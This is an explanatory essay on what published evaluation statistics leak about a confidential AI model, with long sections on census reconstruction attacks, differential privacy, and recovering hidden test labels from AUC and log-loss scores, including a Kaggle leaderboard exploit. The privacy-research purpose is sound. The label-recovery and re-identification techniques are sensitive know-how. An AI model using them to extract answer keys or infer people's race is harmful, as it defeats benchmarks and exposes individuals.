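# What Evaluation Statistics Reveal About a Confidential AI Model

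## What is released when a confidential model is evaluated, and who could learn from it?

AI developers test the models they train, and some of the results usually leave the company. Customers see a few scores in a launch announcement, and auditors and government agencies sometimes get more. The model may stay confidential, meaning that its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), architecture and training data are not public. Many people can still use a confidential model, because chatting with it doesn't require access to its weights. A release is the set of evaluation figures that leaves the company. An observer is anyone who sees a release and tries to infer something the developer did not state in it. The observer might be a rival who wants to know how large the model is, or a regulator who suspects the model can do more than the announcement mentioned.

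Most of the figures come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Accuracy is the share of answers marked correct, and it can depend heavily on the testing software. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a proposal for a common file format for evaluation results, cites the scores of Meta's model LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The model scored 63.7 with one testing program and 48.8 with another.

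Log-perplexity needs no exam questions at all. The tester takes text that was not in the training data and records the probability $p_t$ that the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. Over $N$ tokens the log-perplexity is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p_t$$

A lower log-perplexity is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69, and one that gave each a probability of one quarter would score 1.39. For a base model, which has not yet been trained to be an assistant, log-perplexity is also called pretraining loss. Accuracy and log-perplexity are both aggregate statistics, meaning single numbers computed over many questions or tokens.

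Model M is a hypothetical model with one trillion parameters (individual weights), a number its developer keeps secret. The developer sells access to Model M over the internet and evaluates it on 20 benchmarks of 500 questions each, or 10,000 questions in total.

### How much detail a release can have

The developer of Model M could let out any of the following.

| Level of release | What leaves the developer |
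|---|---|
| One overall index | 1 number |
| Table of benchmark scores | 20 accuracies |
| Per-question results | 10,000 right-or-wrong marks |
| Behaviour embedding | 1 vector, perhaps 1,000 numbers long |
| Full outputs | 10,000 complete answers |

An overall index combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, builds its Epoch Capabilities Index from 41 benchmarks. It estimates their relative difficulty from models tested on several of them, then gives higher scores to models that do better on the harder ones. Another organisation, Artificial Analysis, uses 15 benchmarks in its composite, according to *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a system for displaying evaluation results in a common layout.

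Observers mostly have to work with tables of separate scores. In June 2026 the *Evaluation Cards* collection held 101,955 reported results for 5,816 models, an average of between 17 and 18 per model, so Model M's table of 20 is about the usual length. Accuracy on 500 questions moves in steps of 0.2 percentage points, so a score reported to one decimal place is enough to recover the exact number of right answers. For example, 70.0% means 350. The same score is only a rough measure of general ability, with a standard error of about two points, because another 500 questions of the same kind would have given a somewhat different result. It also doesn't show which 350 questions the model got right, and there are roughly $10^{131}$ ways to choose them.

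Every benchmark run produces per-question results, as *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) points out, and evaluators routinely discard them once they have the average. The format in *Every Eval Ever* stores them in a separate file alongside the aggregate scores. Each record contains the raw question, the reference answer, how the software extracted the model's answer from its response, and the score, with optional fields for token counts and performance. A developer who shares this file reveals the test questions as well as the scores.

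The marks alone can reveal a model's habits. In one analysis, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* examines 1,000 questions from a benchmark meant to test simple deduction, such as: wolves are afraid of mice, Emily is a wolf, so what is Emily afraid of? Grouping the questions by which models got them right produced three clusters that followed the correct answer. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" fell into one cluster, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. The models differed partly in which animal each tended to name, which accuracy figures could not have shown.

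An embedding is a list of numbers that gives an item a position in a space, arranged so that similar items lie close together. A behaviour embedding gives a whole model a position based on its answers. The crudest version would list Model M's 10,000 marks as ones and zeros, so that its distance from another model is the number of questions that only one of them got right. A richer version could include the wording of the answers and compress the result to 1,000 numbers. The position means little until an observer sees which other models are nearby.

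Full outputs are the model's word-for-word answers. They are already available in bulk for some models. OpenEval, the archive that accompanies *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models.

Anyone with the full outputs and an answer key can mark the answers and average the marks to produce the table. If the formula is published, anyone with the table can then calculate the index. Recovering more detailed results from the index or the table requires outside information, and researchers' main disagreement is about how much an observer can do with it.

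### What there is to find out

Whether a release gives away too much depends on what the observer is after, and the possible targets differ enormously in size.

The most an observer could learn is the model itself. They might want its weights, or settle for its function, meaning how it turns inputs into outputs. Model extraction is building a copy of either from information the model gives out. A functional copy can have entirely different weights from the original, as long as it responds to inputs in the same way.

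Facts about the model contain much less information than its weights. They include its parameter count, its training compute, and its ancestry, meaning which earlier model it was built from or whose outputs it learned from. Estimating one of these is called attribute inference. Predicting undisclosed abilities from the published scores is called capability inference. The developer may have tested these abilities without reporting them, or may never have tested them. Model M's trillion weights take up about two terabytes at the usual two bytes each, but its parameter count to the nearest power of ten is just the exponent 12, which might be enough for a rival. Keeping the release short therefore doesn't ensure that such facts stay confidential.

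Exposing training or test data may harm someone other than the developer. A training record could be a patient's medical letter. Private test questions often belong to the people who wrote the benchmark, who keep them private so that no developer can train on them. Membership inference attacks try to determine whether a given record was in a dataset, and reconstruction attacks try to rebuild individual records from published aggregate statistics.

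An auditor can sometimes get permission to see what an outside observer tries to infer. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper and colleagues (2024) distinguish white-box access, which covers a model's inner workings, such as its weights, from outside-the-box access, which covers things like the training method, code, documentation, data and findings from internal evaluations. They argue that auditors with these kinds of access can scrutinise a model far better than auditors who can only put questions to it. A developer might refuse access for the same reason. The two kinds overlap a little, since anyone who holds the weights can count them even if the documentation omits the number.

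### Who is looking

Someone who reads a published table cannot request more results. If Model M's table has 20 scores, the reader has only those 20, but can compare them with the scores of thousands of other models, including open models whose size is public. If size correlates with scores among the open models, the reader can try to estimate Model M's size from its scores.

An auditor who chooses the tests and can keep running them can learn much more, so releasing only averages gives the developer little protection. Suppose the developer of Model M agrees to run any set of questions the auditor sends and to return only the accuracy. The auditor sends 500 questions, then the same set with one removed. If the number of correct answers drops by one, Model M answered the removed question correctly. By repeating this process, called differencing, the auditor can recover the per-question results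 that the developer meant to withhold. A one-question benchmark would reveal a result directly, but a careful developer would refuse to run it.

Many auditors have black-box access: they can send the model inputs and read its outputs, but they can't see its weights. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes this as the weakest form of access to a trained model. It argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, partly because the auditor can then test the system on new inputs instead of relying on old records.

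Developers often sell access to a model through an API, an interface that lets other people's software send requests to it. A competitor with an account can put all the public benchmark questions to Model M and mark the answers itself, so the published table adds little to what it can already learn. A release matters more to the competitor when it covers something the API does not: a model still in the laboratory, results on private questions, or log-perplexity, which nobody can calculate from an API that returns only text. When OpenAI published its own loss figures in November 2026, its chief scientist wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that doing so "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but judged that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this (Pachocki, 2026).

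Observers can also learn from changes in published scores over time. Suppose Model M scored 70.0% on a benchmark of 500 questions, the benchmark's maintainers then delete a faulty question, and the developer reissues the score. If the new score on 499 questions is 69.9%, Model M had the deleted question right, and if it is 70.1%, Model M had it wrong. Anyone who kept the old table can work this out, though nobody intended to make the comparison possible. Longer series of scores reveal other things, such as the pace of a developer's progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines the OpenAI figures, which cover 13 models on one fixed dataset and are therefore far more useful than 13 numbers from 13 different tests.

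One person can be several of these observers. For example, a competitor with an API account also reads the tables and presumably keeps copies of the old ones.

### Hiding the inputs and limiting the output

Cryptography can protect an evaluation's two sensitive inputs, the model and the questions, but it doesn't solve the whole problem. Secure computation lets two parties calculate a result together without either seeing the other's input. A tester could use it to run private questions on Model M without showing them to the developer or seeing the weights.

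That would protect the inputs, but it would not limit what the result reveals. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, distinguish input privacy from output privacy, using a letter as an example. The envelope provides input privacy by stopping the postal service from reading the letter. Output privacy concerns whether the recipient can deduce something the writer did not mean to include, which the envelope cannot prevent.

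Two colleagues use a perfect cryptographic protocol to compute their average salary, and its only output is 50,000. The colleague who earns 40,000 now knows that the other earns 60,000, even though the protocol worked exactly as designed.

Even a demanding standard for input privacy leaves this gap open. The ICO's *How can PETs help with data protection compliance?*, guidance from the British data protection regulator on privacy-enhancing technologies, defines input privacy to mean that whoever processes the data cannot read it, see intermediate values, or work out the inputs from side effects such as query timing or power use. The salary protocol could meet every part of this definition. Output privacy needs different tools. *Federated Computing* (2024), a survey of methods for computing on data that stays with its owners, lists secure multi-party computation for inputs and differential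 privacy for outputs. Differential privacy guarantees that a published result would be almost as likely if any one record were changed, and it usually works by adding random noise.

A programme at the US standards agency shows this division in practice. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, with testing planned to begin in summer 2026, runs volunteered models on test data that their developers cannot see. NIST protects both the models and the data by handling them as controlled unclassified information, a government category for sensitive material, but it posts the results on a public website, where every kind of observer can see them. If Model M went through such a programme and its 20 accuracies were enough to estimate its parameter count, even the most careful handling of the weights would not prevent that estimate.

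The developer could publish less, but then people with good reason to check the figures would be less able to do so. Trask and colleagues describe a bundling problem, in which it is hard to share one piece of information without sharing others attached to it. For example, a person who shows a driver's licence to prove their age also reveals everything else printed on it. Similarly, the per-question file would convince an outsider who doubts Model M's 70.0%, but it would also reveal the model's habits and perhaps the private questions. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that releasing such files should be the norm despite this risk, since without them nobody can tell whether a benchmark measures what its makers say it does. It proposes held-out questions, verified access and delayed release to limit the harm. Statistical agencies have faced this conflict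 for much longer than AI developers have, because they must publish tables about a population while keeping each person's answers secret.

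## What have statistical agencies learned about publishing aggregates?

Published totals can reveal the individual records behind them, as an example with a block of seven people shows. For decades, statistical agencies assumed that combining people's records into totals was enough to protect their privacy. The US Census Bureau kept its files of individual records under much stricter rules than its tables of totals.

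Garfinkel, Abowd and Martindale (2018), in *Understanding Database Reconstruction Attacks on Public Data*, invented such a block, along with an agency that publishes these figures about it:

| Group | People | Median age | Mean age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 7 | 30 | 38 |
| Female | 4 | 30 | 33.5 |
| Male | 3 | 30 | 44 |
| Black | 4 | 51 | 48.5 |
| White | 3 | 24 | 24 |
| Black and female | 3 | 36 | 36.7 |
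| Married adults | 4 | 51 | 54 |

The agency withholds figures for any group of one or two people, such as Black males. A reader can still work out every record by hand, starting by multiplying each group's mean age by its size to get a total. The ages of the four Black residents add up to 194 and those of the three Black females to 110, so the only Black male is 84. The four females' ages add up to 134, which makes the only white female 24. The three males' ages add up to 132, leaving 48 for the two white males. Since the median male age is 30, those two must be 30 and 18.

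One of the three Black females is 36, the group's median age, and the other two have ages adding up to 74. The median for all four Black residents is 51, halfway between 36 and the next age up, which must be 66. The third Black female is therefore a girl of 8. The six adults' ages add up to 258 and the married adults' to 216, so the two single adults' ages add up to 42, and they must be the 18-year-old and the 24-year-old.

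Garfinkel and colleagues expressed the same problem as 164 constraints and gave it to a general-purpose solver, which took about two seconds on a 2013 laptop to confirm that there is only one solution. If the agency also withheld the figures for Black females, there would be two solutions. If it instead dropped the separate rows for females and males, there would be eight solutions, but four of the seven residents would appear in all eight.

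### Subtraction, and what happens with many queries

Differencing, or subtracting one total from another, revealed the 84-year-old's age. The same subtraction works on a model's test scores. If the score goes from 7 of 10 to 6 of 9 after the tester drops a question, the model got that question right.

A minimum group size doesn't prevent this, because groups of 10 and 9 can both be above the minimum. The same subtraction works on groups of a million. An agency that answers queries could try to refuse any query that would expose someone when combined with earlier answers. Computer scientists studied this kind of auditing from the 1970s on, but according to Garfinkel and colleagues it is NP-hard, meaning no known method can do it efficiently in general.

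An observer doesn't even need carefully chosen pairs of queries or exact answers, as Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, proved. Their database is a list of $n$ secret bits $d_1,\dots,d_n$, which could be the right-or-wrong marks on a test. A query picks a subset $q$ of the positions, and the answer is the number of ones there, give or take an error of at most $E$:

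$$a_q = \sum_{i\in q} d_i + \text{error}, \qquad |\text{error}|\le E$$

An observer with answers for all $2^n$ subsets can rebuild almost the whole list unless $E$ grows in proportion to $n$. Nobody can make that many queries, but answers for about $n(\log n)^2$ randomly chosen subsets are enough if $E$ is much smaller than $\sqrt n$. For 10,000 marks, $\sqrt n$ is 100 and the observer needs a little under two million queries.

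Suppose a candidate list is wrong in 1,000 of the 10,000 places. A random subset includes about half of those places. Some of the errors raise the candidate's total and others lower it, so they partly cancel, and the candidate's total typically differs from the true total by about 16. If every answer is accurate to within 5, a single query has roughly an even chance of ruling the candidate out. Enough queries will rule out every badly wrong candidate, and the observer can find a remaining one by linear programming, a standard method for satisfying many inequalities at once.

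To stay safe, an agency must therefore either answer few queries or make its answers fairly inaccurate. A national census does neither.

### The attack on the 2010 US Census

The 2010 US Census published more than 150 billion statistics about 309 million people. A team of mostly current and former Census Bureau staff tried to reconstruct individual records from these statistics in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023).

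The team used 34 of the 180 sets of tables. Most covered census blocks, the smallest areas the Bureau reports on, of which 6.2 million had residents. Two tables together gave the exact number of males and females in each of 38 age bands in every block. The team worked out the remaining attributes, race and ethnicity, by solving constraints, much as in the seven-person example.

A set of records that fits the tables might still be wrong, because a different set might also fit. So for each block the team also calculated how much two fitting sets could differ. In 70% of the inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one set fit. This check uses only published figures, so an outsider can run it and know where the reconstruction is right. Without two of the 34 tables, the share would have been 65% of inhabited blocks, covering 14.3 million fewer people.

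One of these blocks, in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents, 12 Black and four White. The only male aged 67 to 69 was White and not Hispanic. Anyone who knew that a man of that age lived there could look up how the census had recorded his race.

The reconstruction is exact only for the file used to make the tables. That file differed slightly from people's answers because the Bureau had first swapped some households with similar ones elsewhere. The team therefore also tested whether an attacker could attach names to the records and correctly infer those people's answers. They matched the reconstructed records to lists of named people by block, sex and age, then compared the race and ethnicity in each matched record with that person's actual census response.

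The paper focuses most on 3.4 million people in blocks with only one solution. Each was alone in their sex and age band and differed from the block's most common race and ethnicity. The paper's summary gives 95% accuracy for this group, but that figure covers only the people the attack matched. Using a list with accurate names, addresses and ages, the attack made 2.4 million matches, and 95% of them were correct. With marketing lists that a real attacker could have bought around 2010, it made only 587,000 matches, again with 95% correct.

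### Was the attack better than guessing?

In an earlier version of the experiment, 46.5% of the reconstructed records matched a real person on block, exact age, sex, race and ethnicity. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, objected that the Bureau had never calculated how many matches to expect by chance. They simulated 10,000 blocks with realistic sizes and ages, then picked random combinations of age and sex, 52.6% of which matched someone on the block. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block is right for 77.8% of people. From these two rates, they estimated that guessing this way would produce a match 40.9% of the time, not far below the Bureau's figure.

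They were also suspicious because the match rate was higher in large blocks than in small ones, although small blocks should be the easiest to reconstruct. A random record is more likely to match someone in a large block because more people live there. When the Bureau swapped half of all households before running the attack, the match rate fell only from 44.6% to 42.7%, so most of the matches probably don't depend on the data. Ruggles and Van Riper also doubted that anyone would go to so much trouble to learn a person's age, sex and race, which are often available from public records.

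*A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* adds that anyone can guess a person's race from the majority race on their block. It argues that this shouldn't count as an attack, because census data is supposed to allow such inferences.

The critics are right about the national totals. In Abowd and colleagues' own results with the marketing lists, the reconstruction gives the correct race and ethnicity for 41.2% of matches, compared with 45.9% for always guessing the most common combination on the block.

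But overall accuracy is a poor measure of harm. Abowd and colleagues use the example of Lincoln County, West Virginia, where 96.7% of residents identified as White alone. Anyone could guess the race of a woman who lives there, even if she had never answered the census, so the guess reveals nothing from her record. They count an inference as a breach only if an observer could not have made it without that person's record in the tables. In a block with nine White residents and one Asian resident, guessing "White" for everyone is right 90% of the time but wrong about the Asian resident. Among the 3.4 million, the attack was right for 95% of matches, compared with 2.5% for guessing the most common race and ethnicity and 20% for guessing in proportion to the block's population.

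The low match rate in the early experiment also came mostly from requiring exact ages to match. The block tables put most adults in age bands, so the reconstruction had to pick a year within the band. Abowd and colleagues found that 46.6% of reconstructed records matched the original responses on every variable when they compared exact ages, and 91.9% did when they compared age bands. Ruggles and Van Riper don't really dispute this. They write that anyone can easily rearrange the key table into near-perfect individual records, and they explain the 20% match rate in the smallest blocks as the odds of guessing one year out of five. The two sides agree about whether the tables contain the records more than their language suggests. They disagree about whether this harms anyone, and for people who differ from their neighbours, the Bureau's evidence is much stronger.

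### Ranking the guesses

Another dispute concerns census blocks where many sets of records fit the published statistics. *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* (Dick, Dwork and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that starts from a random dataset and adjusts it until its statistics come close to the published ones. The method repeats this many times and ranks each reconstructed record by how often it appears. The highest-ranked records were nearly always in the real data. From a random start, the method beat every baseline tested except sampling from the block's own population, and it ran on an ordinary desktop computer.

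Sánchez, Jebreel and colleagues (2024), including Krishnamurty Muralidhar and Josep Domingo-Ferrer, two of the most persistent critics of reconstruction attacks, reran the experiment with the original code in *An examination of the alleged privacy threats of confidence-ranked reconstruction*. They found that the top-ranked records were the most common ones. In the block data, as many as 800 people shared a single record, so it was nearly useless for identifying any of them. The method almost never identified the rare records correctly, and the false kinds of record it generated outnumbered the real kinds by between 4 to 1 and 48 to 1.

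The method's defenders replied that people who share a record can still lose privacy. If two 46-year-old married men in a survey have the same education and identical records, learning that record reveals both men's incomes. Sánchez and colleagues dismiss the example as made up and unsupported by evidence. The attacker would also have to know that every man who fits the description has that income, which a ranking can't establish, so the ranking is weak evidence of danger to individuals. The criticism doesn't apply to the 97 million people in blocks with only one solution, because there the attacker has nothing to rank.

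### Publishing less

In *Generate-then-Verify*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agency is safe if its tables always leave several solutions. They used census tables about households, which have ten columns, including tenure, household size, and the age and race of the householder. The test covered 500 blocks, typically with about ten households, and used 621 published statistics for each block. Since the real records are confidential, they treated a synthetic version released by the Bureau as the truth. They couldn't fully reconstruct any of the blocks.

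The researchers could still prove facts about particular households. Their program first generates up to 100 datasets that fit the statistics and keeps only the claims that are true in all of them, such as "exactly one household here is a renting couple with a child". It then searches for a dataset that fits the statistics but makes a given claim false. If none exists, the claim must be true. In about 40% of the blocks, they could single out at least one household by its values in eight of the ten columns, and in more than 80% they could do so with six.

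Suppressing small counts helps a lot, but it doesn't guarantee that nobody is exposed. In the blocks tested, removing every count of one reduced the number of households singled out on six columns from 669 to 249. Removing the zeros as well reduced it to 47.

### The older rules

Agencies had many rules for protecting tables before anyone ran these attacks, and most of them are still in use somewhere.

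| Rule | What it prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum cell size | Reading one person's details from a tiny group | Subtracting one large group from another |
| Complementary suppression (hiding extra cells) | Recovering a hidden cell from its row or column total | Combining several tables |
| Dominance rule | Estimating a large firm's figures from a total | Combining totals that include the same firm |
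| Rounding and broad categories | Seeing most changes of a single person | Spotting a change that crosses a boundary |
| Top-coding (reporting, say, "85 or over") | Picking out the very old or very rich | Picking out people who are unusual in other ways |
| Swapping | Being sure that a record belongs to an address | Guessing correctly about most households |
| Output checking | Careless releases by researchers with access to the records | Combining approved results with other publications |

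Statistical agencies use dominance rules because firms vary so much in size. Under a dominance rule, an agency withholds any total in which one or two contributors make up more than a set share. Suppose three steelmakers in a county have sales of 90, 8 and 2 million dollars. Their total of 100 million would pass a rule that only requires at least three firms. But the firm with sales of 8 million could subtract its own figure and learn that the largest sells at most 92 million.

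Rounding has a different weakness. If an agency rounds counts to the nearest 5 and the published figure rises from 10 to 15 when one person moves in, the true count must have gone from 12 to 13.

Output checking relies on human judgement. Researchers work with the confidential records in a secure facility, and staff inspect their results before releasing them. A checker can catch a table cell with a count of one, but can't realistically compare each table with everything the agency has published.

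Swapping protects privacy less than it appears to. When Abowd and colleagues moved half of all households in the data to new locations, about 78% of the attack's matches in the most exposed group were still correct.

### Differential privacy

None of these rules limits how much all of an agency's publications reveal together. Differential privacy does, and Dwork, McSherry and colleagues introduced it in 2006. It applies to the method that produces a release, which must involve some randomness. A method $\mathcal M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible results,

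$$\Pr[\mathcal M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal M(D')\in S]$$

The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) limits how much one record can affect the published results. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, changing your record makes any result at most 1.11 times as likely. With $\varepsilon = 1$ the factor is 2.7, and with $\varepsilon = 10$ it is about 22,000, which gives very little protection. Suppose an observer knows everyone else's record and thinks two versions of yours are equally likely. After a release with $\varepsilon = 1$, they can be at most 73% sure of either version.

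One record can change a count by at most 1, so the agency can meet the definition by adding noise from a Laplace distribution with scale $1/\varepsilon$, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off evenly on both sides. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the noise has a standard deviation of 2.8, so an observer who compares noisy versions of 7 and 6 learns little about the dropped question.

The guarantee weakens predictably as releases accumulate. If an agency publishes $k$ results from the same data, with separate noise and parameters $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_k$, the whole collection is differentially private with

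$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = \varepsilon_1+\dots+\varepsilon_k$$

Privacy losses add up across releases because the probability ratios multiply, a property called composition. Twenty releases at 0.1 each total 2, which corresponds to a probability ratio of about 7.4. An agency can therefore set a total in advance and stop publishing when it reaches it.

Abowd and Schmutte (2018) list other advantages in *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices*. No later processing can weaken the guarantee, whatever else an attacker knows, and the agency can publish its full method apart from the random numbers. But $\varepsilon$ is a worst-case limit on privacy loss, so the actual loss may be much smaller. An agency also can't choose $\varepsilon$ from the mathematics alone, since the choice depends on how much people value accurate statistics compared with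 privacy.

The Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census. When Abowd and colleagues applied the 2020 system to the 2010 data, only 22% of the attack's matches in the most exposed group were correct, roughly what proportional guessing achieves. They judge the resulting tables accurate enough for drawing voting districts. Sánchez and colleagues point out that the method distorts the published figures for very small areas, which include blocks with residents but no adults.

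### The plan for 2030

The Bureau now seems unlikely to use differential privacy in 2030. Beecher Local's *Census Bureau plans 2030 count as 2020 lawsuit continues* (2026) reports that the Bureau's operational plan of July 2025 called for research into improving or replacing the 2020 methods, with a dress rehearsal in 2028 and peak production from 2029. Political opposition was also growing. One critic at a conservative policy group wrote that the government had replaced real communities with "statistical fiction".

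*Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order from the Census Bureau's parent department, the Department of Commerce, took effect on 4 June 2026. It bans differential privacy and every other method that adds noise. North Carolina's state budget office, NC OSBM (2026), explains that the Bureau must make its data coarser and may suppress figures only if nothing else will protect privacy. The order seems to rule out swapping too, so the Bureau can't return to its 2010 system. Most of the details are undecided, including which products the order covers.

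The Association of Public Data Users opposes the order. Its *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026) reports an indefinite delay to the one-year results of the American Community Survey, the Bureau's large annual household survey, and forecasts a dramatic restructuring of the 2030 tables. *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) reports that Census leaders said on 2 August that they were not discontinuing any data products. But if the Bureau can't add noise, it has to publish much less detail or accept more risk. The household experiment suggests that it would need to remove a great deal of detail to be safe.

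### Where the comparison with AI models works, and where it fails

A benchmark result is much like a census table. The model's right-or-wrong marks are the records and accuracy is a count of the correct ones, so differencing works on both. Composition also applies, because each reissued score reveals a little more about the same marks.

But a table of scores is usually far too short for a full reconstruction. The census tables that Abowd and colleagues used contained about 16 independent statistics per person, whereas the hypothetical Model M's 20 accuracies are one number for every 500 marks. Those accuracies can take about $10^{54}$ combinations of values, far fewer than the roughly $10^{3010}$ possible sets of marks.

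The argument about baselines also applies to Model M. Anyone who claims to have worked out its size from its scores should have to show that their estimate is more accurate than a guess based on, say, its release date and price.

The comparison fails when the secret is a fact about the model as a whole. Statistical agencies protect individual records, and Dwork and colleagues wanted users to learn about the population while each person stayed protected. Model M's size and general ability are more like the 96.7% figure for Lincoln County, which the Census Bureau publishes on purpose. Differential privacy for individual questions would hide whether Model M got question 212 right but barely change the 70% score, so an observer could still use the score to estimate Model M's size about as well as before.

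The developer could instead treat the entire model as the one record to protect. Replacing Model M with another model could change the score on a 500-question benchmark from 0 to 500, so the noise would need a scale of $500/\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, its standard deviation would be about 707 questions, more than the whole test contains. Readers could then learn almost nothing from the score about Model M's size or how well it performed.

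## Can evaluation scores expose test data or training data?

A score depends on both the model's answers and the answer key, so anyone who knows the score and the model's answers can try to work out the key. Contestants in machine-learning competitions can try this because websites such as Kaggle give them the test examples and return a score for each set of guesses, but keep the correct labels secret. The makers of a private AI benchmark do much the same when they let a developer submit a model and see its score.

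### From a score to an answer key

The AUC (area under the curve) is a common score for yes-or-no labels. It is the share of all pairs of one positive and one negative example in which the contestant gave the positive example the higher probability.

*Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (Whitehill, 2015) describes a test set of four examples. A contestant submits 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4 as their probabilities of being positive, and the website reports an AUC of 0.75. Only one set of labels produces that score, so the contestant now knows that the first and third examples are positive and the others negative. A perfect AUC of 1 would have revealed less, because three sets of labels produce it.

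On a larger test, the AUC fixes only some of the labels. Suppose a contestant knows that a test has 45 negative and 55 positive examples, and scores 0.985. The contestant ranked about 37 of the 2,475 positive-negative pairs in the wrong order. If any of the seven lowest-ranked examples were positive, more than 37 negatives would rank above it, so all seven must be negative. By the same argument, the top 17 must be positive, which leaves 76 labels uncertain. Whitehill also proved that the number of answer keys that fit a given AUC grows exponentially with the size of the test. For an AUC of 0.75 on 400 examples, it is at least $4\times10^{17}$.

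Log loss reveals far more. It is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p is the probability that the contestant gave to the correct label. This is the log-perplexity formula applied to labels instead of tokens. A contestant willing to accept a poor score can choose probabilities that make every possible answer key produce a different score. *On Primes, Log-Loss Scores and (No) Privacy* (Aggarwal, Xu and colleagues, 2020) does this with prime numbers, and *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) gives a simpler version.

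With three labels, it works like this. The contestant assigns the primes 2, 3 and 5 to the three examples, and for each prime $q$ submits the probability $q/(q+1)$ that the label is 1. The submission is therefore 2/3, 3/4 and 5/6. An example whose label is 1 contributes $q/(q+1)$, and one whose label is 0 contributes $1/(q+1)$. Multiplied together, the three contributions always have $3\times4\times6=72$ underneath, and on top is the product of the primes whose label is 1:

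$$L=-\frac13\ln\frac{\text{product of primes with label 1}}{72}$$

If the website reports a loss of 0.658, the contestant calculates $72\,e^{-3\times0.658}$ and gets 10. The only way to make 10 from these primes is $2\times5$, so the labels are 1, 0, 1. Every whole number has just one prime factorisation, so the method works for any number of labels if the website reports enough digits.

### Rounding and noise

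With three labels, the contestant needs only one decimal place of the loss. The eight possible answer keys give losses between 0.29 and 1.43, and all eight are still different after rounding. But each extra label doubles the number of keys. A loss between 0 and 10 with five decimal places can take a million values, which is enough to distinguish the answer keys for at most 19 labels.

When Aggarwal and colleagues tried the simpler method with ordinary computer arithmetic, they recovered every label from a single score on tests of up to about 10 examples, but the method failed completely beyond 47. The contestant can get round this limit by making more submissions, each targeting a few labels. Giving every other example a probability of one half adds the same amount to the loss whatever its label is, so the contestant can subtract those examples' contribution. Using one submission for every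 five labels, Aggarwal and colleagues recovered all the labels on tests of up to 10,000 examples with a few milliseconds of computing.

Adding random noise to the scores weakens the attack but does not stop it. A contestant who knows the largest error the website might add can submit more extreme probabilities, so that the possible scores differ by more than the noise can hide. One score still revealed 12 labels with errors of up to 0.01, 8 with errors of up to 0.1, and 6 with errors of up to 1, which is about as large as the score itself. With several submissions, the attack recovered all the labels at all three noise levels.

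*Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up paper, extends the attack to many other loss functions. It also shows how the attack can work in contests that ask for a working model instead of a list of guesses. The attacker replaces a neural network's last layer with one that ignores the input and outputs probabilities the attacker chose. The paper adds that the amount of noise needed for safety depends on how many scores the organiser gives out.

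The attack has worked in a real contest. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2017) describes its use in a Kaggle competition to sort cervical scans into three categories. Kaggle allowed five submissions a day and reported the log loss on all 512 test images. Whitehill worked out the labels in small batches, mostly of six images, which have 729 possible combinations of labels. After 98 rounds, the entry had a loss of 0.00000 and ranked fourth out of 848, although Whitehill had never trained a classifier. The organisers based the final ranking on a larger set of images, most of which had never affected a reported score, and the entry dropped to 225th.

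AI benchmarks are usually harder to attack in this way because they tend to report accuracy. Accuracy on 500 questions can take only 501 values, so each score gives less than nine bits of information. The answer key contains 1,000 bits if each question has four options, so even a perfect strategy would need at least 112 submissions to guarantee recovering all of it. If the benchmark's makers also hide the questions, the developer would learn only the letter of each correct answer. Someone who only reads the published table learns even less, since they don't know which answers the model gave.

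### Bias audits that reveal race

Labels can also be private facts about people. A lender may have to show that its decisions don't discriminate by race, while the law forbids it to ask applicants their race for credit decisions. Some firms therefore have developers train models without seeing anyone's race, and a compliance team that holds the data tells them how biased each model is.

*Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* (Hamman, Chen and Dutta, 2022) shows that bias scores can leak protected attributes, such as race, to a model's developers. Its main measure is the statistical parity gap, which is the approval rate in the advantaged group minus the rate in the disadvantaged one. Suppose the test data covers 90 White and 10 Black applicants, and the developers submit a model that approves only one of the 100. The gap is $+1/90$ if that person is White and $-1/10$ if they are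 Black, so the developers can tell the person's race from the sign alone.

Developers can learn an applicant's race by comparing the reported gaps for two ordinary models that differ only in their decision on that applicant. This would look less odd than testing a model that approves only one person. They can also find everyone's race at once, because each reported gap is an equation in the unknown races. If one group is much smaller than the other, they can use compressed sensing to solve the equations with far fewer queries than there are people.

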